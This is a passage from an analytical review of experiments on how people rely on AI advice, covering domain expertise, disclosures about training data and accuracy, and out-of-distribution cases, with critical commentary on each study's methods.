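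The experiment cannot show whether the examples helped, because everyone saw them. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to spot errors in the unfamiliar script, but testing this would require a group who judged the same labels without examples. Participants missed most of the wrong Kannada labels, yet they found the examples for those labels fairly helpful, rating them 3.71 out of 5, slightly higher than the 3.49 they gave for wrong Arabic labels.

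### First impressions and expectations

Recognising a model's errors can distort people's view of the whole model. In a 2020 study that Ford and Keane summarise, Nourani, King and Ragan varied whether people saw a system's correct answers or its errors first. Domain experts who saw correct answers first reported more trust in the whole system than those who saw errors first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several errors.

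This result is about trust and model assessment, so it does not show which group would have followed more wrong advice. It matters to buyers of AI systems because a vendor who opens a demonstration with easy cases may win over the specialists whom the buyer put on the panel to be critical. The panel could avoid this by looking at cases in random order and counting the errors before anyone gives an opinion.

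Experts can also disagree about whether an answer is surprising. In a pilot study reported in *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) showed food-price forecasts to four people who worked in agriculture and food and had similar experience with predictive models. Two trusted the model and two did not. When they first saw the forecast, one distrusted it because prices rose more steeply than he expected, while another trusted it because prices usually rise. The sceptics had good reason for doubt, because the model was a simple curve fitted to past prices and extended five years ahead, which the researchers had chosen only for illustration. Four people are too few to show how experts react in general, but the pilot does show why a measure of how much someone knows may not predict their reaction, which also depends on what they expect to see.

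### Child-welfare screeners and a risk score

In real work, experts usually have information the model lacks. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. A model scored each case from 1 to 20 based on how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. The researchers built a tool, also called Sibyl, to explain the scores. Its main screen listed the factors in a case, such as the child's age or the number of earlier reports, and how much each had raised or lowered the score.

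Thirteen child welfare screeners and twelve people without experience in the field each went through seven cases. The non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a case and decided to "completely defer to the model".

Screeners in both groups found the list of factors helpful in about nine cases out of ten, and often said it had increased their trust. The list could also reduce trust when the model had left out something they knew to be important, which a newcomer could not easily have recognised. But the most common reason for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view. In an earlier trial with the score but no explanations, teams of screeners tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their judgement, although one team went back to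 the family's history because the score seemed too high.

The large gap in reported use does not show that the screeners relied on the model more appropriately, because participants described their own behaviour and the researchers did not report whether the decisions were right. To protect privacy, the tool combined artificially generated data for the factors with real case descriptions in which the names were changed, so it may have been sensible to trust the score less.

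The non-experts Zytek and colleagues recruited were data scientists and social scientists. Some of them probably knew more about machine learning than the screeners did, yet the group reported relying on the model about three times as often. Evidence from 25 people is weak, but it suggests that technical knowledge does not make up for knowing nothing about the cases.

### Tutors who did no better than other people

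Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured how people used right and wrong advice from a language model. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Everyone first completed a short training module, which taught that effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort instead of their talent. The advice came from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and was right 80% of the time.

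Each person judged some responses without AI and others with GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with highlights, written reasons or both. The study's over-reliance averages (66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for the others) include the rounds without AI, when nobody could rely on it. The table below separates the rounds with and without AI, averaging the four conditions with AI.

| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
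| Right answers without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right answers with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers where GPT-4 was wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers where GPT-4 was wrong, with AI | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Wrong answers where GPT-4 was right, without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answers where GPT-4 was right, with AI | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Wrong advice from GPT-4 raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the other group's by 26. Right advice lowered the tutors' error rate by 7 points and the other group's by 11.5. The tutors were less influenced in both cases, as we would expect from people who discount advice in general. Because the advice was usually right, discounting it hurt their accuracy more than it helped. If both groups kept responding in the same way, the tutors would do better only if less than about 58% of the advice was right.

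The tutors' caution did not help them because, as the first row shows, they were no more accurate than the other group without AI, so they had no better basis for deciding when to overrule GPT-4. The training module may have removed an advantage they would otherwise have had, or their experience may not have included judging praise. The tutors were also much younger, at 22 on average against 39, and the researchers recruited them differently, so we can't be sure that their tutoring experience made them follow less advice. They may have felt qualified to disagree with GPT-4 even if they weren't.

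### When people overrate their own skill

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are weak at a task to overestimate their performance because they also lack the skill to see their mistakes. The 249 participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions about the logic of short texts, each one before and after seeing advice from an AI system that was right on four questions out of six. After six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

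| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

People who overestimated their score switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one only about a quarter of the time. He and colleagues conclude that overconfidence leads people to reject good advice. The low RSR complicates this explanation. Overconfident people should at least have kept their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they kept only about a quarter of them, no more than people with accurate estimates did. This measure is very noisy, however, because each person received wrong advice on only two questions.

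A larger problem is that the groups depend partly on the behaviour they are meant to explain. Suppose two people have the same ability and both expect to get four questions right. If one accepts good advice and gets four, while the other rejects it and gets two, only the second counts as having overestimated their score. Rejecting advice can therefore put a person in that group even if confidence didn't affect the decision. It would be better to ask people to rate their skill before they see any advice, then compare that rating with their score when working without advice.

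He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-assessment with a tutorial. About half of the participants worked through four more questions and saw the right answer to each. Those who chose wrongly also read why their answer was wrong and why the right one was right. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four questions, so people could see its mistakes as well as their own. Everyone then answered six new questions.

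Among people who had first overestimated or underestimated their score, the average error in the estimate fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated their score also relied on the AI somewhat better. Their RAIR rose from 0.24 to 0.36 and their RSR from 0.29 to 0.52, but neither change met the study's stricter significance threshold, which corrects for multiple tests. Those who had underestimated their score relied on the AI significantly less well after the tutorial, with their RAIR falling from 0.68 to 0.45 and their RSR from 0.72 to 0.30. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made these people overconfident, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing its mistakes.

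Chance may explain much of this pattern. On six questions, some people score unusually well through luck, and they are likely to have underestimated their score. They will tend to do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial, while people who were unlucky will tend to do better. Average accuracy did fall from 73% to 55% among people who had underestimated their score, and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated it. The same problem affects the improvement in self-assessment, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. The before-and-after tests did not compare these people with similar people who had no tutorial. When the researchers compared everyone with and without the tutorial on the last six questions, they found no significant effect on accuracy, RAIR or RSR.

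The tutorial may have made people's estimates more realistic, but there is no good evidence that it improved their reliance on the AI. Highlighting the parts of the text that influenced the AI did not help either.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies seem to conflict about whether domain knowledge helps. People who knew the script caught many more errors without rejecting more correct labels, whereas tutors caught more errors but also rejected more good advice. The most likely reason is that the supposed experts differed in skill. Everyone who reads English has had years of practice with Arabic numerals, and almost none of the participants would have had any with Kannada. The tutors had a relevant job but were not measurably better at the task.

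Recent work with quiz players supports this explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied expert players who could choose when to use an AI teammate. The players missed a chance to benefit from the AI 3.9% of the time and were misled by it 1.7% of the time. Stronger players matched their trust to the AI's performance more closely, with a gap of 8% between the two, compared with 22% for weaker players. Skill at the task itself therefore went with better judgement about the AI, but also with some under-reliance.

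Other studies count people as experts if they feel like experts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) does this and notes that expertise in this sense implies no professional qualification. It also describes earlier research in which experts tend to reject good advice and novices tend to accept bad advice. If some of those "experts" were only confident, the pattern may reflect confidence as much as knowledge. Real experts also vary. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), domain experts on average understood analyses they had made with AI more than twice as well as novices did, but three of the eight scored zero.

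The studies also used different measures. The screeners described how much they had used a score, the tutors gave answers that were right or wrong, and the people in the income study only agreed or disagreed. The threefold gap between screeners and non-experts therefore cannot be compared with the tutors' ten-point advantage on wrong advice. Ford and Keane's trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the two scripts, even though people missed far more errors in one of them.

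Most of these studies compare people who already differ in many ways, but researchers can also give knowledge to only some participants. Dikmen and Burns (2022), as summarised by Ford and Keane, ran a lending experiment in which some non-experts received information on why each factor matters for a loan. Those people made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the advice of an AI assistant that was occasionally wrong, and they trusted the assistant less. This suggests that even a little relevant knowledge can change how people use advice.

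An organisation that wants its staff to check a model's output could first test them, without AI, on cases with known answers. Job titles and self-ratings are poor substitutes for such a test. If the staff do no better than other people on the cases the model gets wrong, there is little reason to expect an explanation to help them judge when to overrule it.

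## What happens when users are told about the training data?

People who can't check a model's answer may still be able to check whether the model had a good basis for it. If a doctor learns that a model's training data included no patients with kidney disease, they have a reason to doubt its advice about such a patient, even if they don't know which treatment is best.

In experiments, telling people about a model's data and accuracy changes how much they trust the model, how confident they feel and sometimes how often they follow it. There is much less evidence that this information helps them reject wrong advice in particular, because researchers mostly asked participants for their opinions or used cases with no right answer. The main experiments also took place before mid-2023 and used simple predictive models or simulated output, so they are weak evidence about current language models.

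### From a fact about the data to a decision about one case

A developer can disclose several kinds of facts about a model. One of the most common is its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples the developer keeps out of training and uses to test the model. The table gives examples of these facts for the hotel-review model, with some invented details.

| Kind of fact | Hotel example | What the user still has to work out |
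|---|---|---|
| Source | Crowd workers wrote the fakes | Whether a chatbot could have written this review |
| Size | 800 reviews | Whether enough of them resemble this one |
| Who or what is represented | 95% city hotels, 5% campsites | Whether fake campsite reviews look different |
| Labelling | Researchers commissioned the fakes and assumed the rest were genuine | Whether some "genuine" reviews were fake too |
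| Known gaps | No translated reviews | Whether this review is a translation |
| Accuracy on held-out data | 86% | Whether the model does as well on reviews like this one |

Facts about the training data describe the whole collection, but the user has to decide about one review. To use these facts, they must notice that the review belongs to a group the data covers badly, and then estimate how much worse the model does on that group. Even then, they should overrule the model only if they are more accurate than it is on such reviews.

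Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a model performs on a small group, because errors there can have little effect on the total. If the model is right on only half of the campsite reviews, it can still reach 86% overall by being right on 88% of the others.

General information, such as the 86% figure, is the same for every case. It can help a manager decide whether to use the model at all. But because it applies equally to right and wrong labels, it will tend to make people accept more of both, which raises RAIR and lowers RSR.

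Other information is case-specific, such as a warning that the training data contained no reviews like this one. It gives people a reason to doubt some labels and not others, so it can raise RSR without lowering RAIR much, provided the model makes more errors on the cases with warnings.

### Showing people a description of the data

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested a description of training data written for ordinary users. They based it on datasheets, a standard form that Gebru and colleagues designed for developers to document datasets. The description used questions and answers under five headings: how the data was collected, demographics, recommended uses, potential issues and general information.

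They then showed an early version to 17 people and revised it. They removed questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which people understood but did not find useful. They also expanded most of the answers. For example, they had first written only that the labels on a set of face photos came from external sources. In the revision, they explained that a person had judged each expression from the face and the context of the photo. One of the two machine-learning experts in this group would have left out the potential issues, expecting users to complain about them however fair the system was.

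In the main study, 27 people read descriptions of the training data for four imaginary systems. The data for a system that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises facial expressions had small samples, unbalanced demographics and earlier problems. The data for a university admissions system and one that identifies speakers by voice was fairly balanced. The table gives the median ratings.

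| | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the expected direction. But the same two systems always had the flawed data, and people may trust software that recommends bail decisions less than software that recognises voices, whatever data it was trained on. Anik and Bunt could have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the system's task by showing half of the participants a bail system with balanced data. They also had no group without descriptions, so the ratings cannot show whether the descriptions raised or lowered trust overall.

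The interviews are better evidence that people responded to the content. Twenty-two of the 27 interviewees said what they read affected their trust. The other five said they trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed. If many users react like those five, a company could gain trust by publishing an honest description of poor data.

Machine-learning background made no significant difference to any rating. The median trust score was 31.5 among the nine participants with some experience of machine learning (such as a course), 26.75 among the eight with a background in computing or engineering but no machine-learning experience, and 28 among the ten with neither. With groups this small, only a very large difference would have been significant.

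The interviews did show some differences. Three of the nine people with machine-learning experience said they could not judge fairness without knowing which factors the system used in its decisions. Four of the nine thought the descriptions would be more useful to people with their kind of training. The people without it said they had no such trouble, except one who found the English a little difficult. Anik and Bunt did not test anyone's understanding, so either side could be right.

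Eighteen participants said that the demographics influenced them most. Only two, both with machine-learning experience, described comparing themselves with the people in the data. One imagined an applicant from India whom the admissions system had rejected, and said that the applicant would have reason to doubt the decision if only 1% of the data came from Indians. Machine-learning knowledge may make it easier to use information about the whole dataset to judge a single decision. Two people are far too few to establish that, but the idea is worth testing, because a description of the data will not help most readers much with individual decisions if they use it only to form a general impression.

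### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Accuracy is easier to study than demographics because researchers can change one number and keep everything else the same. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach did this in three experiments with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers (*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, 2019). Participants read about a speed dater and their date and predicted whether the speed dater would want to meet the date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

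The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and the others heard that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Each figure was true of a real model, but all the models made the same predictions on the 40 cases in the experiment, so any difference in behaviour came from the stated figure. After 20 cases, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

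Before this feedback, people told 90% or 95% followed the model more than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. After the feedback, it accounted for 1.4%, which was still statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 757 people were told that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. When the model then got only 55% of the first 20 cases right, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect. When it got all 20 right, people who had been told 90% still followed it more. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap of 50% and 90%, and the stated accuracy still made a difference after people had seen the model score 55%. Seeing a model perform poorly therefore weakens the effect of a high stated accuracy but does not always remove it.

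Responding more to a score of 55% than to one of 80% is reasonable. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of 20 cases right, so a score of 80% is only a weak reason to doubt the claim of 90% accuracy. Its chance of getting 11 or fewer right is less than 1 in 10,000, so someone who sees a score of 55% should conclude that the claim was false or that the new cases differ from those in the original test.

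However, in the first experiment, people agreed with the model more often after the feedback even if they had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%, so they do not seem to have been comparing its score with the claim. Yin and colleagues suggest that they compared it with their own. This fits the data fairly well, because only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model on the first 20 cases. The exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90% and an observed accuracy of 55%. Even people who had scored below 55% did not follow it significantly more after the feedback.

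These results seem to conflict with the 2020 picture experiment, in which people followed a model with 72% accuracy about as readily as one with 93%. The difference may be because participants in the picture experiment heard the accuracy figure in a video among much other information, while Yin and colleagues repeated it beside every prediction.

Stated and observed accuracy are both general information about the model. The feedback gave people only a total, so they could not learn which kinds of speed dater the model got wrong. Yin and colleagues also measured how often people followed the model, but did not separate its right predictions from its wrong ones. They suggest giving users a summary of the data to help them judge where the stated accuracy is likely to hold.

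Users may overlook the most useful part of a training-data summary, which is whether the data is relevant. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), who asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. People mostly went by the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often by the data's relevance. One of Anik and Bunt's participants likewise said that nothing else mattered unless the sample was large. But a large dataset can still be a poor basis for a prediction if it isn't relevant, as a million reviews of city hotels would be for judging a campsite.

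### When a statistic about the data misleads

Statistics about smaller groups within the data describe an individual case more closely, but they can also create false expectations. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) studied explanations that address these expectations in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*. A decision tree is a model that reaches an answer through a series of simple questions about the input. One tree predicted whether a child would get a place at a childcare centre, and the other whether a customer would leave a phone company.

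For each case, participants saw how common each outcome was in the data, both overall and among cases that shared one feature with that case. For example, among children who already had good childcare, 54% went on the waiting list and 11% got a priority place. The tree gave one of these children a priority place, because nearly all the children who also had average health and parents with challenging jobs had received one. Someone who saw only the percentages would have expected the waiting list, because the 54%, though correct, covered all children with good childcare rather than this smaller group.

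The 83 participants guessed each outcome, saw the tree's prediction and then compared two explanations. The basic explanation listed the features behind the prediction. Maruf and colleagues call the other explanation conflict-based. It first stated what the data might lead someone to expect, then explained why the tree's prediction was different. Participants preferred the conflict-based explanation to the basic one by 112 comparisons to 45 for childcare and by 117 to 78 for the phone company.

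Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how willing each explanation made them to act on the prediction.

| | Basic explanation | Conflict-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare, prediction matched the person's guess | 3.41 | 3.64 |
| Childcare, prediction did not match | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Phone company, prediction matched | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| Phone company, prediction did not match | 2.83 | 3.25 |

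The conflict-based explanation made the most difference when the prediction had surprised people. This suggests that background information affects which explanation people find useful, since someone who expected the prediction has no conflict to resolve. The longer text may also have helped, since the conflict-based explanations averaged about 60 words and the basic ones 29. The experiment cannot show what effect the statistics had, because every participant saw them.

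Greater willingness to act on a prediction is an improvement only if the prediction is right. On test data, the childcare tree was right 93% of the time and the phone company tree 80%. If the phone company tree's prediction for a customer seems surprising, that customer may be one of the 20% it gets wrong, but a conflict-based explanation always supports the tree's prediction. Maruf and colleagues did not measure whether people became more willing to act on right predictions than on wrong ones.

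Participants knew each tree's overall accuracy but not how reliable it was for the case they were shown. The explanations also left out how many children figures such as "close to 100%" were based on, and 100% of three children is much weaker evidence than 100% of three hundred. Adding that number, and the tree's accuracy on held-out cases with the same features, would help people judge when their surprise was justified. Maruf and colleagues say they intend to study accuracy for individual predictions.

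### Warning physicians about one patient

In early 2023, Hussain, Lam and colleagues gave physicians a case-specific warning (*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, 2024). Most of the 32 participants were still in training, and the group rated its comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5 on average. Each participant considered 12 versions of a case involving a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and chose between two treatments called red and blue.

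They made the choice at least three times for each version of the patient, receiving more information each time:

- the results of a clinical trial, which always favoured red, and whether the patient would have qualified for the trial
- a model's predictions of survival and side effects for this patient
- whether the model's training data included similar patients, and how accurate the model had been on data from elsewhere

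The researchers simulated both the trial and the model.

The third step affected physicians' confidence as a case-specific warning should. For patients who did not qualify for the trial, physicians became more confident in their choice when they learned that the training data included similar patients, and less confident when they learned that it did not. Their ratings of the model's reliability changed in the same way.

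Learning about the training data did not always change physicians' treatment choices. In Hussain and colleagues' scenario K, the patient was too ill to qualify for the trial and had kidney disease, which no similar patient in the training data had. The model predicted that red would not help him live longer and that side effects would be similar to those in the trial. After seeing this prediction, 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. When they learned that the training data included no similar patients, only three switched again, so at least 20 of the 23 kept the treatment they had chosen because of the model.

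The same warning had more effect in two other scenarios. In scenario J, the model predicted that red would improve survival and that blue would have worse side effects. Seven physicians switched to red and confidence rose, but Hussain and colleagues report that both changes reversed after the warning. In scenario L, the model predicted no survival benefit from red but worse side effects from blue, and nine physicians changed treatment after the warning. That result did not meet the study's stricter threshold for multiple tests.

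The physicians received the same warning in all three scenarios, so its wording cannot explain the difference, but the model's predictions may. Physicians generally put survival first, and in K survival was the only point on which the model contradicted the trial. In L the model's two predictions favored opposite decisions, so a small loss of confidence could change the physicians' choice.

The physicians in K may also have had good reason to stay with blue. The trial had excluded patients as ill as this one, so going back to red would still have meant relying on evidence that did not fit him. "There's no good, right answer," one physician said. They had to choose a treatment and could not ask for more tests or a second opinion. Because the patients were invented, we can't know which choice was right or calculate RAIR or RSR. Hussain and colleagues interpret the early switches to the model's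 treatment as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine without enough thought. This is plausible, but the screen may have encouraged the switches by labelling the trial "Population Level" and the model "Patient Level".

Another problem is that the physicians received the warning together with the model's accuracy on outside data. One of the six physicians interviewed about scenario K treated the warning as a disclaimer that did not matter much because the model performed well, and said that the warning increased their confidence because it was honest. Another also pointed to the model's good performance. Similarly, the five people in Anik and Bunt's study trusted the systems more because a description existed. General information that reassures people may therefore cancel out a specific reason for doubt. Showing some physicians only the warning and others only the accuracy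 would test this.

In three scenarios, Hussain and colleagues also told physicians whether the model had passed a replication test, which checked if it could reproduce the trial's result on similar patients outside the trial. Confidence rose when the model passed and fell when it failed, though the changes were significant only for a patient whom the trial had excluded but the training data covered. These results concern confidence and perceived reliability, so they do not show that the test changed anyone's treatment choice. Afterwards, 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe the test. People can apparently respond to a simple verdict on a model without understanding the test behind it, in which case they depend on whoever ran the test to have chosen a relevant one.

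Hussain and colleagues suggest that designers make users review a model's quality before they see its prediction. In their study, physicians read the warning only after they had chosen twice, and people may be reluctant to abandon a choice they have just made. A better test would use past patients with known outcomes and show the warning to some physicians before the prediction, to others after it, and to the rest not at all. The researchers could then compare RAIR and RSR for patients with and without a warning.

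The researchers also told the physicians whether the training data covered the patient, help that many users would not get. In a hospital, someone would have to work that out for each new patient, and Hussain and colleagues note that this is not a simple judgement.

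## Can people notice, or be taught to notice, cases unlike the training data?

Nobody tells most users which cases a model's training data covered, so they would have to notice an out-of-distribution case themselves and then rely on the model less. In a large 2021 experiment, people disagreed with a model's errors more often on some out-of-distribution cases. But people who could not see the model's predictions did the same, so it is doubtful that those who saw them had noticed anything about the model.

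Teaching has had modest results. Tutorials made people somewhat better at spotting fake reviews. A lesson on an AI system's mistakes did not help people tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice, and may have made them reject more of the correct advice.

### Why one level of trust misleads

Suppose the hotel-review model has learned only one clue, that people who invent a stay name the city. In 100 reviews of city hotels, 45 of the 50 fakes name the city, and so do 5 of the 50 genuine reviews. The model labels 45 fakes and 45 genuine reviews correctly, so it is 90% accurate.

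A travel site then uses the model on 100 campsite reviews, again half of them fake. Campsites are hard to find, so genuine campers often mention the nearest town. If 45 of the 50 fakes and 35 of the 50 genuine reviews name a town, the model correctly labels 45 fakes but only 15 genuine reviews. Its accuracy drops to 60%, although the model has not changed and its labels look the same as before.

The table shows how a reader who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of review would do with three different policies.

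| Right answers out of 100 | 90 city hotels, 10 campsites | 50 city hotels, 50 campsites |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 87 | 75 |
| Never follow the model | 70 | 70 |
| Follow it on city hotels only | 88 | 80 |

Always following the model loses almost no right answers when campsite reviews are rare, but it loses five in every hundred when they make up half of the reviews. Trusting the model a little less on every review would not recover those answers. A reader who used their own judgement on a random half of all the reviews would score 72.5 on the even mix, which is worse than always following the model.

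If the reader were right just 55% of the time on campsites, they should follow the model there too.

The move from city hotels to campsites is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and the right answer stays the same. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on models under this kind of shift. A reader who knows about camping can keep using that knowledge, because a campsite review with a given text is as likely to be fake as it always was. If the people who write fakes learned to leave out the city, that relation would change, and the reader's rules might fail along with the model's.

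*Trustworthy Machine Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes differences between training data and later inputs as a persistent weakness that limits how reliable models are, despite the progress of large language models.

### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, created out-of-distribution cases on purpose and compared people's decisions on them with their decisions on familiar ones. They used three tasks:

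- predicting whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again
- predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
- deciding from a short online biography whether someone was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor

In the two crime tasks, participants saw seven facts about each defendant, including age, race and criminal record.

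Liu and colleagues trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the biography model only on texts of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies then served as out-of-distribution cases. The researchers chose these cutoffs to make the models' accuracy drop as much as possible. They had also tried dividing the pretrial data by gender, but accuracy then differed by only about 1%, which shows that a group can be missing from the training data without the model doing much worse on it.

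Each task had 1,296 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, divided at random into six groups of 216. Everyone judged ten familiar cases and ten out-of-distribution cases. One group had no help from the model, and the table compares that group's accuracy with the model's on the same cases.

| | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: model | Out-of-distribution cases: people | Out-of-distribution cases: model |
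|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would score 50% on the crime tasks and 20% on the biographies. On younger defendants, both people and models did only slightly better than guessing, so a participant who distrusted the model had little good judgement of their own to use instead. On short biographies, the model's accuracy dropped but was still eight percentage points higher than people's, so the typical participant would have done best to keep following it.

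Liu and colleagues hoped that people with a model's help would do better than the model alone on out-of-distribution cases. On familiar cases, people did significantly worse than the model in all three tasks, whatever help they had. The gap was smaller on out-of-distribution cases, where people did about as well as the model on the crime tasks but still significantly worse on the biographies.

The smaller gap also appeared in the group that saw no advice, so it does not mean that people used the advice better. On pretrial release, the model's accuracy was 13.4 points lower for younger defendants than for older ones, while the no-advice group's accuracy was 5 points lower. That group therefore went from 7.5 points behind the model on older defendants to 0.9 points ahead on younger ones.

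### Did people notice the unfamiliar cases?

A better test is whether people rejected more of the model's wrong predictions on out-of-distribution cases while still accepting its right ones. Liu and colleagues compared how often people's answers matched the model's on each kind of case.

| | When the model was right, agreement on out-of-distribution cases was | When the model was wrong, agreement on out-of-distribution cases was |
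|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | lower in five of the six groups | lower in all six groups |
| Reoffending | not significantly different | lower in three of the six groups |
| Biographies | higher in five of the six groups | not significantly different in five of the six groups |

Liu and colleagues suggest that people in the crime tasks seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong about younger defendants. But three of the six groups, including the one with no help at all, could not see the model's predictions while they made their decisions. In the pretrial task, the group with no help also matched the model's wrong predictions less often for younger defendants, which cannot have been a reaction to the model's advice.

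A simpler explanation is that people had their own ideas about young defendants, while the model applied patterns it had learned from older ones, so the two made different mistakes. A second opinion is still more useful when its mistakes are different, but seeing the model's predictions seems to have weakened this advantage. In the pretrial task, the three groups that saw predictions all agreed with the model's wrong ones about younger defendants significantly more often than the group with no help.

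Participants agreed with the model's right predictions about biographies more often when the text was short. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long text makes people confident enough to overrule the model, while a short one makes them turn to it for help. That may be part of the reason, but short biographies may also have been easier to classify, since people with no help matched the right predictions more often on them and were more accurate overall.

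A more informative study would tell a random half of the participants that the model had learned only from defendants aged 25 or over. If that half then rejected more of the wrong predictions about younger defendants than the other half did, without rejecting more of the right ones, the information would have helped. Researchers could also ask participants to pick out the cases they think are unlike the training data, which would measure whether they notice such cases separately from how they respond to them.

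Software can detect some cases that differ from the training data, so people don't need to notice them. For example, it can compare a defendant's age with the youngest age in the training data and display a warning if the defendant is younger. This is harder for a biography or a photograph, which can differ from the training data in many ways that no single number measures.

### What interactive explanations changed

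Liu and colleagues also tested whether people would find more errors if they could experiment with the model. Participants in five of the groups first worked through five or six training examples with explanations and saw the right answers. Some groups then got no further help, and others saw the model's predictions with explanations during the main task.

The ordinary explanations were feature-based, with coloured highlights. The interactive ones also let participants change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Participants could look up the weight of each feature too.

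Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over ordinary ones in any task, on either kind of case. They also did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, such agreement was highest in the group that had interactive explanations throughout, though not significantly higher than in the group with ordinary ones. Yet in both crime tasks, people who had interactive explanations throughout were more likely to say that the help during the task was useful. User ratings alone would therefore probably give a misleading picture of whether such a tool works.

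One reason may be that people didn't know what to look for. In a pilot study with 15 people, some hardly touched the controls and others used them extensively. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The controls also didn't show where the training data ended. A model trained on people aged 25 and over will still produce a prediction for a 20-year-old, so moving the age slider shows what the model predicts but not whether the training data support that prediction.

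Experimenting may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong features. After the task, people with interactive explanations were more likely to say that age and type of offence had influenced their pretrial decisions, and less likely to mention earlier convictions, which were more closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to mention race and sex. Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations might reinforce existing biases. They acknowledge that race was among the strongest predictors in the reoffending data, so some participants may only have been reporting a real pattern in the data. The evidence is also indirect, because it relies on what people said about their decisions.

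### Judging a model by whether it agrees

In many real settings, people learn whether a model was right only much later or not at all. A university cannot find out how a rejected applicant would have done, and a long-term investment may take years to succeed or fail. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied what people use instead to decide how much to rely on a model.

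Lu and Yin's participants predicted speed-dating outcomes, as in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, and answered both before and after they saw the model's prediction. Lu and Yin knew from a pilot study with 315 people which cases people felt confident about and which answer most of them would give. They used 20 of these high-confidence cases in the first part of the experiment and set the model to match the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Participants got no feedback on whether the model was right. On the next ten cases, they relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often in the first part.

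This rule of thumb has some basis. Someone who is right more than half the time will tend to agree more with a good model than with a bad one, as long as their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of cases, and with a 60% accurate model in 54%. But over 20 cases that is about 13 agreements against 11, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

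It helps to look only at cases where people are confident, provided their confidence is justified. For cases they get right 90% of the time, the two agreement rates are 82% and 58%, which are much easier to tell apart. But Lu and Yin found that people were sometimes confident and wrong. Someone who is only guessing will agree with each model half the time, so people who know nothing about the subject can't learn anything from agreement.

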